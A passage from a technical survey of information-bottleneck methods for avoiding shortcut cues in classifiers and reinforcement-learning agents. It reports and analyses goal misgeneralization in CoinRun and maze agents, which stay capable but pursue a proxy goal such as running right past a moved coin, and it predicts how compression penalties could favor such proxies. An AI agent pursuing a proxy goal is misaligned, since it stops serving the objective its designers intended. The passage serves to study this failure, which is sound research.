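|---|---|
| Plain training | 9.9% |
| Compression (IB-ERM) | 9.9% |
| Invariance (IRM) | 20.4% |
| Both (IB-IRM) | 43.8% |
| Proposed method | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 84.7% |

A classifier that follows only the color gets 9.9% accuracy. Plain training and training with the compression penalty have the same mean and spread to two decimal places, so the penalty seems to have had no effect.

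The oracle, a classifier tested in the same environment it was trained in, is the wrong upper bound for this comparison. Label noise limits a classifier that uses only the digit's shape to about 75% accuracy, so the oracle's 84.7% means it also used color. Measured against 75%, the proposed method looks better than the table suggests. But the table may also understate the other methods, since IRM and IB-IRM both scored between 67% and 68% in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on what appears to be the same task.

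### Asking a person to label altered examples

The proposed method, *counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck* (CSIB), uses compression to find a cue and a person to judge it. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear encoder and classifier with the compression penalty, subject to an accuracy threshold.
2. Split the input into the directions that the encoder uses and those that it ignores. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, does this.
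3. Take one training example and make two altered copies. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Ask a person to label both copies.
5. If the labels differ, the encoder is using the intended cue, so stop and keep the classifier. If they are the same, the encoder is using a proxy, so delete those directions from all the data and return to step 1.

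For the cow classifier, the two copies might show the same cow on extremely green ground and extremely sandy ground. A person would label both "cow", so the method would delete the background and train again, without anyone having to guess beforehand that grass is the problem.

Unlike in earlier methods, compression here only has to keep the two kinds of cue apart; it doesn't have to favor the intended one. The proof shows that a lowest-entropy encoder never mixes them, because mixing in an independent source of variation raises the entropy without improving accuracy. One pair of labels is then enough to tell which kind the encoder has found.

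Deng and Jia prove that the method works for all three relations between cue and proxy that they consider, but when the intended cue is a noisy function of the proxies, the proxies must also be separable. The method needs only one training environment. It replaces support overlap with the weaker assumption that any linear rule optimal for the intended features in training remains optimal in the new environment.

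The guarantee relies on linearity throughout. The proof also assumes that the input is a rotation of the underlying features, which is stricter than the invertible mixture in the paper's general setup. With a nonlinear encoder, no fixed set of directions corresponds to what the encoder uses. Changing a photograph along a linear direction in pixel space would also rarely produce a picture that a person could sensibly label. The paper suggests first learning a representation in which the cues are linear, but learning one is an unsolved problem.

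The method also takes human effort, because each round needs a new pair of labels. A round may remove only one direction, so removing a proxy with thousands of dimensions could take thousands of rounds.

The trainable version also penalizes variance instead of entropy, and variance doesn't always separate the cues. In the cow-and-camel task, the proposed method had the same 22% error as compression alone. The labels must have differed in the first round, which ended the procedure while the encoder still gave some weight to the background. On the other two tasks, errors varied widely between runs when each method had three settings, but were at most 2% when each had ten.

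### Replacing prediction with the effect of an intervention

A person's answers are one source of knowledge from outside the training data. Some methods for reward models use explicit labels of the bias, and others use knowledge of what causes what. The *causal information bottleneck* of Simoes and colleagues belongs to the last group. With the penalty weight on compression, it minimizes

β I(X;Z) − I_c(Y | do(Z)).

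The second term is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone sets Z to a value, rather than observing it. Nobody can set a representation directly, so setting Z to z means setting the input to one of the values that the encoder could map to z.

An ordinary dataset contains no such interventions, but it can sometimes reveal their effects. In the mouse example, strain affects both body mass and mutations. If the data record the strain S, the effect of setting the mutations to x is

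p(y | do(x)) = Σₛ p(s) p(y | x, s).

This compares mice within each strain and then averages over the strains in fixed proportions, which removes the correlation that the strain produces.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on simulated mice with four possible mutations. Either of the first two adds one unit of body mass. Having both adds two further units, or only one with the third mutation. The fourth has no effect, but how common it is depends on the strain. The algorithm was given the probabilities and told to adjust for strain, but it was not given the equations. In 95% of runs it correctly grouped the combinations of mutations into four levels of effect, ignoring the fourth mutation. The ordinary bottleneck failed on data with such a common cause. The compression penalty was set to zero in these runs, so the only compression came from limiting the code to four values.

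In principle, this objective solves the problem of proxies that take fewer bits than the intended cue. Changing the background from grass to sand doesn't change whether the animal is a cow or a camel. A code that stores only the background therefore has no effect on the label, and the objective gives it no reward, however few bits it takes.

Estimating the effect is harder, because the formula requires examples of each combination of cues. In Deng and Jia's second dataset, no training cow has a camel's background, so more data of this kind would not show what happens when one does. Someone has to create the missing examples, as CSIB does with its altered copies.

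### Restricting the encoder to causally relevant inputs

*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* uses causal knowledge to select the encoder's inputs before compression. The encoder receives only the *Markov blanket* of the variable it has to predict: its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, no other variable improves the prediction.

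In the paper's main illustration, a few stable causes determine the target, apart from noise, and a large block of proxies depends on the same causes. In the new environment, the relation between the causes and the proxies changes sign. The restricted bottleneck had an R² of 0.82 and the unrestricted one −15.89, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 is the score for always predicting the average.

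The restriction helps in this comparison, but why it helps is less clear. The paper attributes the collapse to the proxies dominating a tight bottleneck. But it also proves that for linear, Gaussian data like these, the restricted and unrestricted bottlenecks have the same solution if the probabilities are known exactly. Because the causes are fully informative here, the exact objective would give the proxies no weight. The failure must therefore come from estimating the solution from limited data, or from the implementation.

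To use the method, the developer must know the Markov blanket or estimate it from data. The method also assumes that the relation between the blanket and the target is the same everywhere. Deng and Jia's second dataset violates this assumption. The label determines the proxy in that dataset, so the proxy is a direct effect of the label and is inside the blanket. To exclude it, the developer would have to keep only the label's causes or already know that this effect is unstable.

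### Class names as anchors

Language offers outside knowledge that is much easier to obtain. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, train an image encoder to match fixed text codes. They take these from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, by encoding the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The loss has three parts:

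- a classification term that moves each picture's code toward its class's text code and away from the others
- a compression term that makes the codes of pictures in the same class point in the same direction
- an alignment term that makes the average direction of each class match its text code

The last two serve as a stand-in for I(X;Z|Y), the information about the picture beyond its label.

With a standard ResNet-50 image network, the method averaged 75.4% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods. On NICO++, which tests pictures in unfamiliar settings such as autumn scenes or rocky ground, it reached 95.7%, versus 82.6% for the best competitor. Compression accounts for much of the gain on DomainNet, a 345-class benchmark, where adding the compression term to the classification term raised accuracy from 35.5% to 57.6%.

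Replacing the text codes with random ones hurt less on OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, than on the larger DomainNet. On OfficeHome, random codes scored 76.6%, compared with 79.0% for text codes and 74.4% for the best earlier method. On DomainNet, random codes scored 36.4% and text codes 58.3%. The meaning of the text therefore seems to help mainly when there are many classes to tell apart.

None of these results shows what happens when the proxy takes fewer bits than the intended cue. A text code specifies the target representation for "cow", but not which pixels the encoder should use to produce it. If every training cow stands on grass, an encoder can map grass to the code for "cow" and satisfy all three terms. The benchmarks change the style or setting of the pictures, but they don't include a cue that predicts the training labels perfectly and then reverses at test time. Lyou and colleagues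 also acknowledge that the networks may have been pretrained on similar pictures, although their method kept its lead with a network less likely to have this problem.

### Treating the best predictor as the shortcut

A bottleneck keeps the features that are most informative about the label per bit. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) instead assume that the features most correlated with the label are the shortcut, and their method, SITAR, makes the classifier less sensitive to them.

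The method trains the classifier together with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from it. The classifier takes this code as input. The training encourages *disentanglement*, meaning that each dimension of the code controls a separate feature, such as color. In each batch, the method computes vⱼ, the absolute correlation of dimension j with the label, and adds random noise to that dimension in proportion to vⱼ. The classifier is trained to predict the correct label from the noisy code and to give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

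For small amounts of noise, this adds a penalty of roughly

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² (∂f/∂zⱼ)²,

where f is the classifier's output, zⱼ is a dimension of the code and α is the strength of the noise. The full expression also includes a term for the curvature of f. The derivatives make up the *Jacobian*, so Pal and colleagues call the method targeted Jacobian regularization. It leaves the proxy in the representation but discourages the classifier from responding to it.

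In the original two-cue example, the label's correlation is 0.8 with the shape and 0.9 with the background. The squared weights are 0.64 and 0.81, so SITAR's penalty falls about a quarter more heavily on the background, whereas Arpit and colleagues' variance penalty fell more heavily on the shape. But if the shape matches the label 95% of the time and the background 90%, SITAR penalizes the shape, the intended cue, more. Like a bottleneck, SITAR has a built-in assumption about which cue is the proxy, and training data alone cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

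The guess fits colored digits. In one trained code, a single dimension controlled color and correlated with the label at 0.72, while the dimensions that changed a digit's shape correlated less. The table shows accuracy when the test reverses the link between color and label.

| Training examples whose color matches the label | Plain training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
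| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The same settings worked for every row, and the method lost about four points when color carried no information. It still helped at 70%, where color predicts the label slightly less well than shape does, probably because the code spreads shape over many dimensions, each only weakly correlated with the label.

Pal and colleagues improved accuracy in the reversed test by targeting the noise at particular dimensions. Adding equally strong noise to every dimension did not improve it. Targeting requires a disentangled code. When the code was poorly disentangled, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as a model would get by following the color.

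Natural backgrounds are harder to isolate than the color of a digit. The researchers tested SITAR on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds, after training only on birds in their usual surroundings. For the worst-performing combination of bird and background, SITAR was right 31.0% of the time, compared with 23.9% for plain training. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to the background being spread across the picture, like the grass behind a cow, so a few dimensions of the code cannot capture it.

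Starting from a pretrained image network raised the worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, compared with 72.6% for plain training. That experiment was easier because the training data included some birds in unusual surroundings and the researchers selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Computing that score requires labels for the backgrounds, so someone still had to know which cue was the proxy.

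## Compression in game-playing agents: the CoinRun experiments

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, so a change in the agent also changes its later training data, whereas a classifier's training data stay fixed. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019), Igl, Ciosek and colleagues argue that this makes the noise in a variational information bottleneck (VIB) harmful as well as useful. They changed the method to avoid the harm and tested it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to collect a coin.

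CoinRun later provided the best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin after training and found that their agents ran past it. They did not use a bottleneck, and Igl and colleagues did not move the coin, so neither study tested whether a bottleneck prevents this failure.

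### How noise disrupts learning

Both groups used *actor-critic* agents. The actor, or policy, gives each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, which is called a rollout, and then uses the recorded data for several updates. For each recorded action, the update moves the policy in the direction

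w × (r + γV(s′) − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, r is the reward, V is the critic's estimate, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The bracketed term is the *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the critic estimated. The *importance weight* w is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability during the rollout, which corrects for the data being slightly out of date.

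A VIB adds noise to the network, and Igl and colleagues identify three ways this can do damage. One is that noise during rollouts can make the character jump into lava. The episode then ends early, and the agent collects no data on the rest of the level.

Noise also disturbs the importance weight. If one draw of the noise gives an action a 50% chance and the next draw gives it 60%, the weight is 1.2 even though the network has not changed. Finally, a noisy critic gives noisy advantages, which makes updates to both the actor and the critic less reliable.

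Their remedy, *selective noise injection* (SNI), switches the noise off wherever it does not help to regularize the policy. The rollouts and the critic always run without noise. For a VIB, that means using the mean of the code instead of a random draw. The policy update is then a mixture,

λ × (update without noise) + (1 − λ) × (update with noise).

The first part keeps the importance weights steady, and the second part keeps the regularizing effect.

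Setting λ to 1 removes the noise entirely, so nothing limits the information that reaches the policy. The policy receives only the means, so the encoder can set every standard deviation to 1 without losing information. The KL penalty then reduces to half the squared size of the means. A network can lower this penalty by shrinking its means and enlarging them again in the next layer, as it could with the variance penalty that Arpit and colleagues used. On CoinRun, λ = 0.5 worked better than λ = 1, so the noise itself seems to have helped.

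### The bottleneck loss in an actor-critic agent

A classifier's code has to predict a label, but an agent has no labels. Igl and colleagues use the agent's own actions instead and weight each one by its advantage. Their loss is

E[−advantage × log q(a|z)] + β E[D(p(z|s)‖r(z))],

together with the usual loss for the critic and a bonus for keeping the policy varied. As before, p(z|s) is the encoder, r(z) is a fixed Gaussian prior, and q gives the action probabilities from the code. The critic also works from the code z, so it has no other access to the picture. They call the agent IBAC, for information bottleneck actor-critic.

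The derivation of this loss treats the frequency of each action multiplied by its advantage as a probability distribution over correct answers. The analogy is loose because advantages can be negative and average to zero under the agent's own policy, so the products can't be scaled to form a distribution. The gradient is still sensible, but β no longer sets how many bits about a label justify keeping one bit about the input. The threshold at β = 1, above which an exact bottleneck stores nothing, therefore has no special meaning here.

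The paper gives two reasons for compressing. Early in training, an agent has seen only situations near the start of a level, and data with so little variety are likely to contain accidental correlations. Compressed features also have a tighter worst-case bound on the generalization gap. But that bound assumes that new data resemble the old, and the paper acknowledges that "higher compression does not guarantee robustness under a shifting data-distribution". It calls robustness a reasonable assumption in most environments because the same rules, such as physical laws, apply throughout.

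This argument covers how the world responds to actions, but not which object brings the reward. Moving the coin in CoinRun doesn't change how gravity and lava work.

### A general pattern and a less general one

Before turning to games, Igl and colleagues tested the VIB on an artificial classification task with an intended cue and a proxy. Each example was a row of 100 numbers and belonged to one of five classes. The class determined a long pattern, to which they added noise, and a short pattern of 20 numbers, which overwrote part of the row at one of three positions. Only the short patterns carried over to the test set, so they were the intended cue and the long patterns were the proxy.

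Every model fitted the training data perfectly, so test error showed how much each one relied on the short patterns. Weight decay and dropout gave similar results. The VIB did better, particularly when examples were scarce or when the two kinds of pattern were almost equally general.

This is a proper out-of-distribution test, since the proxy is useless in the test set. But the experiment makes the intended cue take fewer bits to encode than the proxy. "Less general" here means that the proxy has more versions per class, each covering fewer examples. If there are ten long patterns per class, recording which one occurred takes 5.6 bits (log₂ 50). A short pattern with one version per class takes at most 3.9 bits, even counting its three positions.

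A flexible encoder could reduce either cue to the class itself, which takes 2.3 bits. But doing this with the proxy requires more data, because the encoder has to learn that many different patterns indicate the same class. The test therefore favors compression, as did the digits with several colors per class. It did not include the opposite case, in which the proxy has fewer versions than the intended cue.

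### Rooms, doors and new CoinRun levels

Multiroom is a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a green square by passing through one, two or three rooms and opening the doors between them. The game generates a new layout for every episode, so an agent rarely sees the same situation twice and can't succeed by memorizing. Over 30 training runs per method, IBAC with selective noise injection solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room layouts. The other fully trained agents solved under 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room layouts.

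This large difference shows that the bottleneck helped agents learn a task that the others mostly failed to learn at all. It isn't evidence about proxies, because the agents were trained and tested on the same distribution of layouts and nobody had planted a misleading cue.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game with separate training and test levels, to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level.

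Igl and colleagues trained on 500 levels and tested on new ones of the highest difficulty. All their agents used weight decay and data augmentation, which covered random parts of the picture with colored rectangles. Adding dropout or batch normalization (which rescales a layer's activations) made test scores worse, although batch normalization had been part of the best earlier agent. IBAC with selective noise injection was the only addition that clearly improved on the two basic regularizers. The comparison used three training runs per method.

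Without weight decay and augmentation, the bottleneck made learning faster but did not prevent overfitting, and test scores fell as training went on. Igl and colleagues conjecture that it finds more general features early but still overfits in the end.

A later comparison was less favorable to IBAC-SNI. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) tested the published IBAC-SNI code on all 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, using the settings that had worked best on CoinRun and training agents on 200 levels of each game. As a percentage of the score of PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard algorithm that IBAC-SNI builds on), its median test score was 86.2% and its mean was 102.9%. On CoinRun itself, IBAC-SNI scored 8.7 and PPO scored 8.5. A coin is worth 10 points, so IBAC-SNI collected the coin in 87% of levels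 and PPO in 85%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Some of the scores for individual games look odd.

| Game | PPO, new levels | IBAC-SNI, training levels | IBAC-SNI, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| StarPilot | 24.7 | 26.7 | 4.9 |
| BossFight | 7.7 | 7.9 | 1.0 |

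IBAC-SNI beat PPO on new levels in six games. In five of those six, it scored higher on new levels than on the levels it had trained on, and in Heist and Leaper the score on new levels was more than double. Good generalization can't easily explain this, so there may be an error in the evaluation. The averages therefore deserve little weight, although the CoinRun scores look normal.

Even a clear gain on these test levels would not show whether the agent had learned to look for the coin or to run to the right. New CoinRun levels have new obstacles, but the coin is still at the far right, so both strategies get the same score.

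### Raising the penalty gradually

A strong penalty at the start of training can stop an agent from learning anything, because the cost of storing information outweighs the first weak signals from the reward. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with no penalty and raise β slowly. The agent first learns to play and then learns to do so with less and less information. They maximize

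E[total reward] − β E[D(p(z|s)‖r(z))],

so β is a price in units of reward. This scheme let them reach much higher values of β than training with the full penalty from the beginning.

In one test, an agent trained on three random layouts of a small maze, and then trained again on a fourth. With β = 0.05, it came close to the best possible score on the new maze about twice as fast as an agent without a bottleneck. Setting β = 0.0001 gave almost no benefit. The agent received rewards in the new maze, so the test measures how fast it relearns.

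The most striking results come from CartPole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In training, the pole's length ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 and the strength of the push from 7 to 13. The agent without a bottleneck failed at unfamiliar lengths, while the compressed agent handled almost all of them. The compressed agent also scored over 195 out of 200 in all six combinations of lengths 1.7, 3.4 and 6.8 with forces 80 and 160. The largest length and force are each more than twelve times the training maximum.

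The gains were smaller on simulated robots. Compression helped a two-legged running robot mainly when its body was lighter than in training. For a humanoid, the average reward at unfamiliar masses and joint settings was about 30% higher with a well-chosen β.

The choice of β matters a great deal. On CartPole, the agent could handle more unfamiliar settings as β increased, but the number dropped sharply once the encoder lost information that the policy needed. Lu and colleagues plotted this curve using the test settings, which a developer would not have when choosing β.

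These experiments change the physics but not the goal. The pole's angle and speed matter in the same way whatever its length, and no cue in the training data points to a different goal. The results are good evidence that compression can keep an agent competent in unfamiliar conditions. But an agent can stay competent and still pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did when the coin was moved.

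### What agents do when the coin moves

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues something other than the intended goal, such as when it dodges every monster on its way to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything useful.

They made the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for a goal, or it was following a rule that involved no goal. When an agent in a grid world went to the goal's former location, the probability that its path was goal-directed was 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else.

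In the CoinRun experiment, agents trained on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was then placed at random, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this with the same amount of training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Most coins lie on or near the path to the right, and a policy that ignores the screen and only runs and jumps to the right collected 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from dying less often. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

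The coin may still have had some influence on the agents. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it somewhat less often.

In another test, the end wall was permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so its goal was "go right" rather than "go to the wall". The critic had learned a different proxy, since its value estimates were highest next to the wall. Adding or removing the coin in 950 images had no discernible effect on those estimates.

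Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's representation retains no information about the coin. They trained a second network to decide, at each step, whether to hand control to an expert. This training used levels with moved coins, so the network could learn directly from situations where the agent needed help. One version received the raw image, and another received features from the agent's second-to-last layer.

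| Input to the helper | Asks for help with the coin present | Asks for help with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper responded to the coin. The second mostly asked for help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the ledge strategy worked well and the second helper might have learned it even if the features retained some trace of the coin. But if they are right, ordinary training discarded the intended cue without any compression penalty.

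### Changing the training levels

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was randomly placed in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

Some proxies are harder to remove. In a maze game, agents trained by Langosco and colleagues learned to run to the upper right corner, where the cheese had always been. They kept relying on the corner even when the cheese moved within a region near it, until that region was quite large.

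*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes automatically choosing training levels where the agent's regret is large. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. For an agent that always runs right, the high-regret levels are those with the coin somewhere else. The paper proves that an agent that comes close to minimizing its worst expected regret can't misgeneralize in this way, whereas one that maximizes average reward can. In grid worlds, training with existing regret-based methods was more robust than training on random levels, but it did not always find the ideal policy. The approach requires a level generator that can produce high-regret levels.

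Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. Their proprietary algorithm then proposed two goals that each fitted the training rewards, in effect "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin". After a person chose between two example pictures, further training raised the share of coins collected to 71.70%. Without that choice, an agent trained to pursue both goals reached 65.42%. As in Deng and Jia's method with altered photographs, one human answer resolved an ambiguity in the training data.

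### What the two-cue analysis predicts

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have added an information bottleneck to an agent and then moved the coin. The analysis of the two-cue example suggests that the results would be discouraging if the coin never moved in training.

The penalty applies to information the representation holds about the current picture, not to what the network has built into its weights. If the correct direction is always "right", the network can treat that as a constant, and running right takes 0 bits. The direction then resembles the proxy in Deng and Jia's first dataset, which never varied within an environment. The agent still needs bits for lava, monsters and ledges, but not for its goal.

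Storing the coin's position, by contrast, takes bits and doesn't improve any action in training, so a compression penalty favors dropping it. If the coin still slightly influences ordinary agents, as the comparison with an invisible coin suggests, compression would probably remove that influence too.

An encoder could avoid the penalty by computing the direction from the character to the coin and storing only that. During training the direction would always be "right", so storing it would take 0 bits, and the exact objective would score this encoder the same as one that ignores the coin. The penalty is therefore at best neutral toward tracking the coin. Learning to recognize a coin also takes extra work and brings no more reward, so training is unlikely to produce such an encoder.

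The critic also needs information about how close the reward is. The wall and the coin appear together, so either one provides this information and the other is redundant. Since IBAC's critic uses the same code as its actor, the code would probably keep one of them, but the objective does not determine which.

Experiments without a bottleneck show that it is hard to predict how an agent will resolve such ties. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in color but not in shape, 89% of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than color. In both cases, the agent has to store the object's location. That location is the same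 whether the agent finds the object by color or by shape, so a penalty on storage would not favor either feature.

Brown and Young also found that goals learned in a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. This may be a problem for the gradual scheme of Lu and colleagues, because the agent learns to play before the penalty takes effect and may already have learned the proxy by then.

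The prediction changes once a few training levels have the coin elsewhere. Suppose the coin is to the left at 1% of the points where the agent must choose a direction. The coin's direction then takes 0.081 bits to store and provides 0.081 bits about the correct choice, while "always go right" provides none. Because the coin's direction fully determines the correct choice, an exact bottleneck that predicts this choice would keep the direction for every β below 1. So compression need not undo the benefit of more varied levels.

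Compression can remove a rare signal more easily under the losses that agents actually use. If missing those coins loses the agent 10 points in 1% of levels, the signal adds only 0.1 points per level on average. When β penalizes information in units of reward, a fairly small β could be enough to remove that signal.

The maze with the cheese is an even harder case for compression. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares near the corner, its position takes 4 bits to store, while the corner's position takes none because it never changes. Knowing where the cheese is saves only the last few steps of the search, so a strong penalty would probably produce an agent that heads for the corner and looks around when it gets there. Because the intended cue takes more bits to store than the proxy, compression should make the agent rely more on the proxy.

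All of this would be straightforward to test by training agents at several values of β, some with the coin always at the end and some with 2% of coins placed at random, and then running them on levels where the coin has been moved. The results would need to separate three outcomes: taking the coin, running past it to the end, and dying or getting stuck on the way. A heavily compressed agent may reach the end less often only because it can no longer see the lava, and counting only the runs to the end would make this look like a weaker proxy goal. The share of coins each agent collects would also need to be compared with the share it collects when the coin is invisible, since agents can pick up more than half of the coins by accident.

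## Compression over time in control and imitation learning

IBAC, the bottleneck agent that played CoinRun, penalized the information it took from each frame separately. But an agent sees hundreds of frames in a row, most of them much like the last one, and its own actions affect what it sees next. Later methods use these facts to penalize only some of the information an agent takes in. This changes which cues the agent can store with little penalty, and the penalty for some proxies becomes much smaller.

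### Charging for information about the goal

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, penalize only information about the goal. Their agent receives a goal G at the start of each episode, such as the direction of a target, and maximizes

E[reward] − β I(A;G|S),

where A is the action and S is the agent's current state. The penalty equals the average KL divergence between the agent's policy and a *default policy*, which is its average behavior in that state over all goals. It is therefore zero in a corridor, where every goal calls for the same action, and positive at a junction, where the goal decides which way to turn.

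The agents learned habits that carried over to larger mazes. After training on two rooms, the InfoBot agent solved mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, largely by following walls, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. In another task, the agent had to find an object in one of several rooms. In the two larger versions, InfoBot succeeded 81% and 61% of the time, while the same network without the penalty (β = 0) succeeded 44% and 24% of the time.

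These tests changed the size of the maze but did not include a misleading cue. The objective could favor such cues, because it penalizes using the goal, which is the intended cue, but not using anything visible in the state. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for turning toward the goal at a junction, and a stripe on the floor points to the goal 95% of the time in training. Because following the stripe is not penalized, the best policy ignores the goal and follows the stripe once β exceeds 0.235. Without the stripe, the best policy at that β would still turn toward the goal 95% of the time. In mazes where the stripe is unrelated to the goal, the agent that learned to follow it would be right only half the time.

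### Robust Predictable Control

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes information about the whole sequence of observations. Its method, RPC, maximizes reward while limiting I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) to C bits per episode, where sₜ is the observation at step t and zₜ is its code.

An ordinary VIB compares each code with a fixed Gaussian prior. RPC replaces this prior with a learned model, m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ), that predicts the next code from the current code and action. At each step the agent receives the adjusted reward

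r(sₜ,aₜ) + β [log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁)],

where φ is the encoder and β is the price of information, which training adjusts to meet the limit. On average, the bracket is minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the model's prediction. If the model predicts the next code perfectly, the two terms cancel and the new observation costs nothing. The agent pays only for what it could not have predicted.

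The same adjusted reward trains the encoder, the model and the policy, so the agent can also reduce its information penalty by going where events are easy to predict. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed without collisions, compressed policies overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. They used more bits per observation when they came within 15 meters of another car. Caution was a welcome side effect here, but the penalty discourages the agent from entering any situation that needs close attention, including ones the designers want it to handle.

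RPC compresses far more efficiently than earlier methods. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it earned a return of 3,562 using 0.3 bits per observation. A VIB with memory, in the form of a recurrent network, earned 1,978 at the same rate, and the VIBs without memory earned about 530.

Eysenbach and colleagues then tested robustness in several ways:

- **Missing observations.** They deleted observations at random and let RPC use its predicted code instead. When many observations were missing, RPC earned more than the alternatives, including agents with separately trained prediction models.
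- **Adversarial attacks.** They computed small disturbances to make a four-legged robot perform as badly as possible. Disturbances to its physical state flipped agents that used 3 or more bits onto their backs, while agents using fewer bits stayed upright. Compressed agents also did better when the attack altered their observations.
- **Changed physics.** Compressed policies coped better with a heavier body and a more slippery floor.

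They also prove that an agent acting entirely on predicted codes loses at most R√(C/2) compared with one that observes the world, where R is the highest possible return. The bound reaches R when C is 2 nats (2.9 bits), and beyond that it is uninformative because no agent can lose more than R. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation reaches 2.9 bits in about ten steps.

Like the tests by Lu and colleagues with varied pole lengths, these tests leave the goal unchanged, so they are evidence about competence but not about proxies. The paper also reports that policies using few bits often get less reward on the training task.

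### Why a persistent proxy is nearly free

A proxy that never changes during an episode is easy to predict, so a sequence penalty counts its information only once. Suppose a warehouse robot turns left or right 100 times per shift. An arrow, the intended cue, always shows the correct side. The floor color, a proxy, is one of two equally common colors and stays the same throughout the shift. In the training warehouse, it indicates the correct side with 90% probability, independently at each turn.

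The table shows how much information it takes to store each cue for a whole shift. "Separate" means each observation is compared with a fixed prior, and "sequence" means a model predicts each code from the previous one, as in RPC. In the new warehouse, the floor color is unrelated to the correct side.

| What the code keeps | Separate cost | Sequence cost | Correct turns in training | Correct turns in new warehouse |
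|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow and floor | 146.9 bits | 47.9 bits | 100 | 100 |
| Arrow only | 100 bits | 68.3 bits | 100 | 100 |
| Floor only | 100 bits | 1 bit | 90 | 50 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50 | 50 |

If each correct turn gives a reward of 1, the separate penalty favors the arrow alone for every β up to 0.5. The floor incurs the same penalty but yields less reward.

Under the sequence penalty, storing only the arrow is never best, because also storing the floor color makes each arrow easier to predict and lowers the total from 68.3 bits to 47.9. Once β exceeds 0.213, the ten extra correct turns no longer outweigh the penalty on the 46.9 bits that the arrow adds. The best of these codes then stores only the floor color, until β reaches 40.

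The sequence penalty favors whichever cue is more persistent. If the arrow stayed the same for the whole shift and the floor color changed unpredictably, the penalty would favor the arrow. But scenery, lighting and level layout tend to persist, while the events an agent should respond to are often unpredictable.

Agents may learn to compress in a similar way even if their developers never added a compression penalty. Many recent agents learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next. A common way to train one is to predict the next observation's code instead of its pixels. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss used for this already contains compression terms of this kind.

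### Two views of one sequence

Fan and Li (2022), in *DRIBO*, instead judge relevance without labels or rewards. They alter each sequence of observations in two random ways, for example by cropping the images differently, and assume that whatever the two versions share is relevant to the task and the rest is irrelevant.

With Z₁ and Z₂ as the codes of the two versions, and o₁ and o₂ as the observations, the loss at each step is

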